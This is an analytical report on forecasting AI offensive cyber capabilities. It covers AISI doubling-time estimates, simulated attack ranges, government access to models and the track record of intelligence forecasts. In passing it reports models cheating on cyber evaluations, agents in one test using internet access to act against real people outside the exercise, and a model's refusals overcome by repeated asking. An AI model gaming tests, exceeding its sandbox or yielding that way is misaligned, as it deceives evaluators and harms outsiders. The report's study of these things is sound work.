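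The models then attempt the exercises. They solve most of the short ones and fewer of the long ones, so AISI can estimate each model's time horizon, which is the length of exercise it solves 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes.

AISI plots the time horizons of each period's most capable models by date and fits an exponential curve, whose steepness gives the doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

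Kendall and Jarvis were probably referring to the length of such exercises when they wrote in April that capabilities were doubling every four months. Their figure is slightly shorter than the 4.7 months AISI published, perhaps because they wrote a week after the Mythos announcement and had seen newer results.

The February estimate is fairly robust. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate results on software tasks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used METR's method on hacking tasks with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

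Lyptus also found a doubling time of 9.8 months when it counted from 2019, so the estimate depends heavily on the starting date. If AISI's November estimate used data from further back than its February one, part of the drop from 8 months to 4.7 came from the choice of period rather than from faster improvement in the models.

The measurements are weakest for the newest models. Only six of the exercises take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and few people have been timed on any of the six. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI can say that such a model is very good at twelve-hour exercises, but it has no exercises long enough to show where the model would start to fail.

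Even that result understates what the models can do, because AISI limits them to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per exercise. Without the limit, they succeed so often that no time horizon can be calculated. Newer models gain more than older ones from a higher limit, so the current one probably also hides some of the acceleration. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that, in general, raising such limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move.

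Evaluations can also overstate a model's capability. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Unless the testers notice, a model that gets the answer by a shortcut scores higher than its hacking ability warrants.

### Eight times or thirty-four times

The difference between doubling times of 8 months and 4.7 months compounds. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t/d* in *t* months. Over 24 months, an 8-month doubling time gives three doublings, or 8-fold growth, while a 4.7-month doubling time gives 5.1 doublings, or about 34-fold growth.

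| Months after the assessment | Growth if doubling takes 8 months | Growth if doubling takes 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 18 | 4.8 times | 14 times |
| 24 | 8 times | 34 times |

Suppose two teams of analysts each write a two-year assessment when the best model has a time horizon of 16 minutes. One team thinks the horizon doubles every 8 months, so it expects models to complete tasks of a little over two hours after two years. The other team expects faster doubling and forecasts tasks of about nine hours, which is more than a working day for an expert. The two teams would give a bank or a hospital quite different advice.

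The teams would also struggle to tell early which of them was right. One team forecasts 27 minutes at six months and the other 39, and measurement uncertainty could easily be as large as that gap. The difference would not be obvious until most of the two years had passed.

If growth follows the faster trend, the eightfold increase that the first team expected after 24 months will arrive after 14. Its assessment will remain officially current for another ten months, even though newer models will already have surpassed the ones it describes. The two forecasts stay within a factor of two of each other for about eleven months. An agency this unsure of the doubling time should probably not let an AI assessment stand for more than a year.

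Neither NCSC assessment gives a doubling time, so outsiders cannot tell which of these teams its analysts resembled. The analysts could not have used AISI's estimates, since the November 2025 figure came six months after the second assessment. If "to 2027" includes the whole year, that assessment looks ahead 31 months, over which the slower rate gives growth of about 15 times and the faster one about 97 times.

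A task 34 times as long does not mean 34 times the damage, and AISI describes its curve as an imperfect model, not a prediction. But a two-year assessment has to assume some rate of progress, whether or not its analysts state it.

### A simulated company network

The exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires many steps in the right order. AISI therefore builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. The best known is The Last Ones, a company network of about 20 machines where a complete takeover requires 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that an expert would need roughly 20 hours.

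In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. Because the model got stuck on the ordinary office computer systems, AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

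About a month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but it is less likely to explain the success on Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had never finished. The model's name had not changed, so a company that looked up "Mythos Preview" in the April results could not have told that they were out of date. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which suggested that the gains were not confined to one family of models.

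These ranges are easier than real networks. The model starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in. Nobody is watching for intruders, much of the usual defensive software is missing, and the model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences.

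AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted way through. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December AISI announced that two models had solved it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

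Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as admitting that a misconfiguration in the test gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended, though no passwords. The models therefore beat a somewhat easier range than the one AISI had made its prediction about. This does not seem to have reassured AISI much. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

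GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. That reliability also matters, because an attacker can't rely on a tool that succeeds in only 3 out of 10. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so repeated attempts would be cheap too.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and again nobody was defending the network. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that they also aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. For companies with less secure networks,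 the test is unrealistic mainly because it has no defenders, and some of these companies have none on duty at night anyway.

Zero Energy is the clearest case so far of government testers making a dated prediction about models. They had been testing frontier models for three years and had access to some before release, but their prediction was still too low.

### How old the evidence is

The American threat assessment of March 2026 used information available up to 14 March, so on some subjects it was very current. It included a claim by hackers linked to Iran, made only three days before that date, that they had erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company.

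Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 24 days after the cut-off. The assessment contained no forecast of models' hacking ability, so the announcement did not refute anything in it. But anyone who used the assessment for the rest of the year was relying on a document that omitted Mythos Preview, which had alarmed two British ministers within eight days of its announcement. If the next edition appears in March 2027 and AISI's February trend holds, time horizons will have grown about sixfold in the meantime.

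The analysts stopped collecting evidence in the same month that Anthropic polled its research staff about how much more they produced with Mythos Preview. So many people in San Francisco were already using the model while the agencies were finishing a document that does not mention it. Some American officials may have known about the model, but if so, they kept it out of the public text.

AISI's figures have aged just as quickly. In December 2025 it published an estimated doubling time of 8 months, but by February its staff privately believed the figure was 4.7 months. The public learned of the new figure in May, in a post that ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* dates to about a month after the launch of Mythos. By then two models had beaten the new trend. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon grows by more than half during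 a three-month publication delay.

People in government see test findings sooner than the public does. The prime minister saw the Zero Energy findings before AISI published them, according to a Turkish report, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version. When AISI published the findings, GPT-6.2 Astra had already been on sale for two weeks, with safeguards that the tested version lacked. Hospital security staff, for example, therefore learned what the model could do without safeguards two weeks after customers could start looking for ways around them.

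Testing can also stop. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used the internet access it gave them for realism to act against real people outside the exercise. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could not resume most of its work until around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During those weeks the government had less evidence of its own about models that were changing fast. AISI has since tightened its controls, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off. Analysts may learn less from these safer tests about what a model would do on the open internet.

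In December the NCSC told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. By that standard, its own May 2025 assessment, which was supposed to last until 2027, was out of date within nineteen months. The NCSC had already published new judgements in November.

### What each side sees alone

Developers know more about their next model than anyone else does. They see it during training, watch their own staff use it on real work, and know how much computing power its successor will get. Anthropic's figures on how much of its code Claude writes come from this kind of internal evidence, and no outside test could have produced them.

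A developer also sees how customers use its models, which is how Anthropic could describe a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI did most of the work. But a developer sees only the attackers who use its own service, and it has no comparable view of its rivals' unreleased models.

Government testers can compare models from different companies. AISI has described voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it has agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It ran the same exercises on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and could see that two competitors had made a similar jump within weeks of each other. This is much better evidence of a general trend than either company had from its own model.

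AISI also tests open-weight models. In the summer of 2026 it found that the best ones matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The older figure is close to Amodei's rule that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so his rule may be slightly out of date, at least for hacking. If the gap holds, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November 2026, between mid-March and mid-June 2027. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, AISI has said that comparable capabilities may appear in open-weight models in 2027. But it had warned in the summer that its measured gap did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps.

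Open-weight models give the agencies a larger share of the evidence, because once attackers run a model on their own machines, its developer cannot watch them, ban them or take the model back. Finding out who is using the model, and against whom, falls to people who investigate break-ins and intercept communications. Safeguards hardly slowed AISI's testing of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused an exercise but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

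Developers have better evidence than the agencies about what models will be able to do in the next few months, and government testers' early access only narrows that lead. The agencies have better evidence about whether the whole frontier is moving and who is exploiting it. The Five Eyes warning of June 2026 was mostly about the models, where the agencies' evidence is second-hand. AISI later wrote that the jumps in capability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had prompted "international warnings", presumably including that one. If so, the agencies may have relied largely on tests that AISI had already published, and would not have needed secret information about the next model.

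### Access by agreement

Governments can see only what developers agree to show them of unreleased models. The American counterpart of Britain's AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. In late 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In July 2026, the two bodies published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

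On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the leading role to an intelligence agency, the NSA. The order directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up, within 60 days, a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department need only be consulted, through its standards institute, and the order does not mention CAISI.

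Classified tests can include weaknesses that testers could never publish, and developers cannot train a model to do well on questions they have not seen. But the results will be hard for anyone else to check. Lyptus and METR can compare their own numbers with AISI's doubling time, and critics can point out that it depends on six long exercises. If the NSA calculates its own doubling time, the public will probably see only a warning that describes it in words, without the number.

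The order also creates a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they give it to "other trusted partners". That is slightly more generous to the government than access before release, which is how The Cipher Brief describes it. Officials would get a model like Mythos Preview, which went first to vetted organisations, before those organisations and well before the public. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

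Thirty days is plenty of time to run existing tests. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took about 15 hours, so testers could repeat it dozens of times. But thirty days is much too short to build a new test if a model turns out to be too capable for the old ones. Zero Energy took five months to build, so even the 90 days in the draft would not have been enough. A government that wants to learn more than that a model passed every test has to have a harder test ready before the model arrives, and so has to guess how good the model will be.

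Other governments have had to wait longer. The European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos only around 1 June, eight weeks after the announcement, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Australia, Canada and New Zealand are also in a weak position, because most of the leading developers are American. Sharing among allies helps. In May, AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to share research findings and work together on evaluation methods.

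The security ministers of the Five Eyes countries discussed AI in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. Their host, Tony Burke, said that the "massive acceleration in the capacity to cause harm" through AI had dominated the talks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat Terrorism, Organised Crime*. AI is less prominent in the communiqué, which the UK government published on 28 August as *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026). The full text, in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), commits the ministers to working more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models". The ministers also compared lessons from national exercises rehearsing an AI emergency, and discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny.

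The ministers did not list those characteristics or say how many days before release would count as "timely". They also did not say whether all five governments would get access at the same time, which could determine whether an analyst's next assessment in Wellington or Ottawa describes the newest model or the one before it.

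## Independence, incentives and the cost of a wrong warning

Agencies and developers both stand to gain or lose by what they predict, so they may exaggerate their evidence or play it down, even when it is good. An alarming forecast may therefore raise suspicion, but an honest forecaster may also issue one, because it can make sense to warn people about something that will probably not happen.

### When a warning pays

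Suppose a hospital can protect its network for £1 million, and an attack on the unprotected network would cost it £20 million. The protection costs the same whether or not an attack comes.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital acts | £1 million | £1 million |
| Hospital does nothing | £20 million | Nothing |

If the probability of an attack is *p*, doing nothing costs the hospital *p* times £20 million on average. More generally, if acting costs *C* and prevents a loss *L*, acting saves money on average when *pL* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C/L*. For this hospital the threshold is 5%.

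An agency that put the chance of an attack at 10% should therefore warn the hospital, even though it thought an attack unlikely. If 100 such hospitals acted on the same warning, they would spend £100 million and avoid about ten attacks that would have cost £200 million. About ninety would have paid for protection they didn't need, and some would probably complain about the false alarm.

On the British yardstick, "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, at least five times the hospital's threshold. The NCSC could therefore have called fully automated attacks unlikely in May 2025 and told hospitals to prepare for them at once without contradicting itself. Amodei's worry about a botnet taking over the internet also makes more sense as a warning than as a forecast. If the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, even a 1% or 2% chance would justify spending a lot to prevent it.

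The Five Eyes statement of June 2026 is harder to defend in this way. Much of its advice took so little effort to follow that it was worth taking even if the warning was unlikely to be right, and the agencies may mainly have wanted boards to act. But they wrote that models were "anticipated" to exceed expectations. That is a claim about what they thought would happen, so it is fair to judge it as a forecast.

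In practice the threshold is usually higher than *C/L*. If the hospital's £1 million prevented only half of the loss, the threshold would rise to 10%. False alarms also make people less likely to act on the next warning. If each one does harm *K*, a warning is worth issuing only when *p* exceeds (*C* + *K*)/(*L* + *K*). With *K* at £1 million and fully effective protection, the hospital's threshold rises from 5% to about 9.5%. Nobody has a good figure for *K*, but a British company that received an urgent letter from ministers in April 2026 and a Five Eyes warning in June may well take a third warning less seriously.

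The threshold also differs between readers. A water company whose protection costs a quarter of the loss it prevents has a threshold of 25%. If the agency put the chance at 15%, the hospital should act and the water company should wait, but neither can work this out from a warning that gives no probability. The agency usually knows more about *p*, while its readers know more about their own costs, so the agency should publish its estimate of *p* and let readers compare it with their own thresholds.

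### Pressures on the agencies

The consequences of a wrong forecast can be different for an agency than for the public. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, an official commission criticised American agencies for a failure of imagination. No commission is set up when agencies warn of an attack that doesn't happen. Officials who mainly want to avoid blame will therefore warn at a lower probability of attack than the hospital would choose, especially since the hospital pays for the protection.

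Past failures can also make analysts cautious. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but after the invasion inspectors found no stockpiles. British intelligence made a similar mistake, and after the Butler review of what had gone wrong, the government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. Rules that make analysts question their sources and test rival explanations protect mainly against claiming too much. Analysts trained under these rules have good reason to choose the weaker of two words, and researchers who have scored analysts' forecasts have found them underconfident.

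Both pressures can exist in the same agency because they affect different documents. Analysts and reviewers work on a formal assessment for months, and an exaggerated judgement would embarrass them. A chief executive signs a public statement to get people to act. This would tend to make assessments cautious and statements alarming, which roughly matches the NCSC's assessment of May 2025 and its statement of June 2026.

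Mythos Preview was announced between those dates, which probably explains most of the change without any appeal to motives. But the NCSC's annual review in November was milder again, even though models had kept improving since June, so the type of document seems to matter too.

Agencies are also close to policy. The NCSC, for example, forecasts threats and advises organisations how to meet them, so a growing threat is an argument for giving it more money and staff. In the United States, the head of the intelligence community is now also involved in AI policy.

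### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to also lead a new AI task force. Trump calls it the Super Intelligence Force because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead in AI and will report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump also named as members the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The post puts Clayton in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

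Clayton had already argued against an American pause in AI development, one of the main policy debates. In September he told CNBC that other countries would keep developing AI during a pause. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he said, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*.

American analytic standards require assessments to be independent of political considerations. Clayton doesn't write the assessments, but the National Intelligence Council works under him. Analysts who concluded that an American model was likely to cause a disaster within a year would give the public an argument for the pause that their director had rejected on television. A finding that Chinese developers were only months behind would support his case. Both findings could be true, and the analysts could give the second more space without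 being ordered to.

Combining the two jobs has advantages. Clayton is responsible for "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, which is hard to do without good intelligence about those threats. He can also act on secret evidence faster than a director who has to persuade somebody else first. Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton's early reception in Washington was mostly positive and that the task force was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Clayton is therefore trying to restrain the companies even though he opposes a pause.

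The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. Its members include the FBI, which is both a police force and part of the intelligence community. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force's duties include advising on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". This would put an FBI analyst in an awkward position if they thought that only burdensome regulation would prevent some attack.

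The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which would make the report due on 1 February 2027, counting from Clayton's appointment. The force does not appear to have published anything by early December, so there is nothing yet to check for bias. If the report gives a date and a probability for serious harm from an American model, that will be a good sign that Clayton can do both jobs. A report that discussed only foreign misuse would be harder to interpret, because foreign misuse is a real danger and also the one that best suits the policy.

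### What developers stand to gain

AI developers pay for chips and data centres long before customers cover the cost, so they need investors who believe that much better models are coming. A forecast of powerful AI within two years helps persuade them. It can also help a company recruit staff and influence laws. Anthropic's March 2025 forecast, for example, appeared in its policy recommendations to the White House.

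Jack Clark repeated that forecast to Politico the same week. Willison (2025) wrote in *Politico*, a blog post about the interview, that he tends to ignore such claims, especially from companies "who are both raising money and trying to influence US technical policy". He took Clark more seriously than most because Clark has written a good newsletter for years. A forecaster with a good reputation risks damaging it by exaggerating, but the risk is much smaller when nobody can check the forecast for several years.

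Regulation gives developers reasons both to exaggerate and to play down what their models can do. A large company can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor, and a warning about Chinese models supports export controls that hold back Chinese rivals. But governments may also take a warning literally and restrict the company that issued it. In June 2026, after an American order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models, the company stressed that the flaws in question were minor. A developer can therefore emphasise to investors how capable its models will be while stressing to regulators how little has gone wrong with them.

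In the autumn of 2025 Yann LeCun criticised Amodei for warning about the dangers of advanced AI while building it, according to The Decoder. LeCun has an interest too, since he has founded a company that will do well if language models turn out to be a dead end. Nearly everyone who knows enough to forecast frontier models well works in the field, has invested in it or has a public position to defend, so ignoring all of them would leave very few forecasters.

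### Asking for a slower pace

Several of the executives accused of promoting their products have asked for ways to slow down. More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among them. A slowdown would probably cost their companies money and reduce the value of their own shares, which suggests that their forecasts are not only a way to raise funds.

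But the signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing down in case it became necessary, which commits nobody to slowing down now. If the government did slow every company at once, the leading companies could keep their lead, so a slowdown would not necessarily be against their interests.

David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until earlier in the year, supported the idea of a slowdown but told the executives to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". They can reasonably answer that a company that slows down alone will lose customers to its rivals, and that the danger will arrive almost as soon anyway. But Anthropic later delayed its next model without waiting for anyone. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than the statement because the company had to give something up.

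The signatories are not a random sample. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely than others to take a job building it, and once they join, most of their colleagues will share their view. A company could therefore publish forecasts that are much too early even if nobody there exaggerated.

### Forecasts borrowed from industry

Official forecasts sometimes come from the same executives. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (20 May 2025), the European Commission president said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said.

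The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) asked the Commission for the documents behind that sentence. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The first three run companies that profit when people expect rapid progress.

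On 10 November the ICCL sent von der Leyen a letter asking her to retract the statement, as Combs (2025) reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*. More than 70 scientists had signed it, a number that later passed 200. The letter, which peberanek (2025) reposted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, names the three executives and calls their claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". It leaves out Bengio, an academic and Turing Award winner, whose claims are the hardest of the four to attribute to a profit motive.

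The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. A spokesperson said in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios. This fits the speech better than the critics allowed. Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget, because 90% of the existing one was allocated in advance, and she said in the next sentence that nobody could determine where innovation would lead. A flexible budget would be useful even if AI stalled, so she could make her case without claiming that human-level AI was likely soon. But she did make a forecast when she said "we expect", and the spokesperson was in effect withdrawing it.

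RTÉ reported that the ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman that at least one link in the Commission's answer came from ChatGPT. Staff may have looked for sources after the speech, though one link is weak evidence of that. If they did, the four names show who agreed with the sentence rather than where it came from.

The critics have a stronger case against more expensive policies. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, point out that the Commission's plan for AI also expects the next frontier models to bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years, and in Ireland data centres already used 22% of the electricity in 2024. If AI falls short of expectations, a flexible budget can be spent on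 something else, but much of the money spent on unneeded data centres would be lost. A more expensive policy should therefore require a higher probability that the forecast is right, and better evidence than a few executives' statements.

Politicians had picked up the industry's language before. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) reports that in 2023 the British prime minister Rishi Sunak spoke of the threat of "superintelligent" AI after meeting AI company chiefs.

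In March 2025, two months after leaving office as President Biden's top adviser on AI, Ben Buchanan gave his view of the future in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. In his introduction, Klein said that people from AI companies and from government had been telling him, independently of each other, that AGI would arrive during Trump's term. Klein noted that Buchanan had no connection to an AI company.

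Excerpts in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, an online discussion of the interview, confirm that Buchanan expected something transformative soon. He said the Biden White House had been laying a foundation for a technology that would arrive after it left office and that the next team would have to deal with. He thought one could consistently "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that such AI was coming "pretty soon" without having a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus, a critic of the interview, also took Buchanan to be endorsing near-term AGI as a real possibility.

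The title claims more than the interview supports. Buchanan was one former official, and a participant in the discussion objected that a government is too large and incoherent to "know" something so complicated. But Buchanan had a better basis for his forecast than von der Leyen gave for hers, because he relied on a trend line, and other people can examine it and argue about where it leads.

### Counting the same evidence twice

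Even if Klein's sources in government and in the companies never spoke to each other, they could have relied on the same evidence. Both groups read the same papers and saw the results of the same models, most of which came from the developers. Buchanan had no financial interest in the companies, so he is less likely to have exaggerated. But if the trend lines were misleading, both he and the developers would have been wrong.

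A hypothetical example shows how much independence and incentives matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will reach some level by a given date. A developer then announces that it will, and the reader judges that the developer is three times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7, or 56%. If a government investigates for itself and reaches the same conclusion with equal reliability, the odds triple again to 27:7, or 79%. If the government merely repeats what the developer told it, the estimate should stay at 56%. If the developer would have made the announcement whether or not it was true, neither the announcement nor the government's repetition of it should move the reader from 30%.

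Most official forecasts fall somewhere between these cases. AISI needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model, but it runs its own exercises and can get a result that the developer did not expect or want. Its findings are therefore additional evidence about what that model can do. They are less independent as evidence about next year's models, because AISI and the developers extend much the same trends to predict what those models will do.

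A useful test of independence is whether the government would have said the same thing if the companies had said the opposite. Von der Leyen's speech probably fails, judging by the sources her staff named. The Five Eyes statement cannot be judged this way because the agencies named no sources.

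## How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

A forecaster's past accuracy is a better guide to her reliability than her access or motives. But most intelligence organisations do not track their forecasts, and so do not know how good they are, according to Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021). Friedman and Zeckhauser say in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the American agencies do not track theirs systematically either. Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from Canada, a few American experiments and a series of forecasting tournaments, and nearly all of it concerns politics and war.

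### From a word to a score

The simplest way to turn a probability word into a number is to take the middle of its range on the yardstick, which makes a British "highly likely" 85%. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, instead asked readers what probability a forecast implied. In one example, a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate called outside involvement "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq. Five readers put the implied chance that outsiders would not be a major driver at 70% to 85%, with an average of 79%. If the five had disagreed widely, Lehner and colleagues would have concluded that the forecast meant very little.

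Somebody then has to resolve the forecast, which means deciding whether the event happened. Lehner and colleagues gave this job to experts who had seen neither the original wording nor the readers' numbers. One expert judged the Iraq forecast definitely false. Another could not answer, perhaps because nobody had defined a "major driver".

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose an analyst gives each of five events an 80% chance, and four of them happen. The forecasts for those four each score (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and the fifth scores (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. The average is 0.16. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25 whatever happened.

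The score combines two skills. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur, and *discrimination* is the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but he doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A second forecaster says "60%" before every wet day and "40%" before every dry one. She discriminates perfectly and scores 0.16, but she is badly underconfident. Her listeners can correct for that once they notice the pattern, but his can't work out which days will be wet from a forecast that never changes.

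Many analysts told Lehner and colleagues that scoring forecasts was impossible or unwise. Their best objection was that a warning can prevent the event it predicts. If an agency forecasts attacks on hospitals and the hospitals fix their systems in response, the forecast will look wrong because the warning prevented the attacks. This is a real problem for forecasts of harm but a much smaller one for forecasts of capability, since warning hospitals doesn't make an AI model weaker.

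Lehner and colleagues replied that without scoring, people judge forecasts from memory, which makes forecasters seem more accurate than they were. Political experts in one long study misremembered their own probabilities by 10 to 15 percentage points, in the direction of what had happened. An analyst who wrote that something "may occur" can honestly remember having thought it probable if it occurred and improbable if it didn't.

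### The Canadian record

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts made between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. In the internal versions of their reports, the analysts had given each forecast a probability out of ten, so Mandel and Barnes did not have to infer it from the wording. Two experts from outside the division judged what had happened, and agreed on 90% of the 50 that both checked.

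The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074, where lower is better. Forecasting the events' overall rate of occurrence every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts' discrimination, or ability to tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't, lowered the score by 0.182 from that baseline, while their imperfect calibration raised it by 0.016. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and they rarely hedged by giving a probability between 40% and 60%.

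Most of the calibration error was underconfidence, as when it rains every time a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain. The analysts were most underconfident about hard questions and about those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes suspect the cause is a norm of caution among people who have to defend their judgements to sceptical managers and ministers. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* adds that analysts' training warns against overconfidence but virtually ignores underconfidence, which may make their assessments less informative to decision makers.

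Mandel and Barnes also tried correcting the forecasts afterwards by making them more extreme, changing 75% to 90%, for example, and 25% to 10%. This reduced the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But they chose the correction using the same forecasts on which they tested it, so it would probably do less well on new ones. They advised other agencies not to copy it without studying their own forecasting records.

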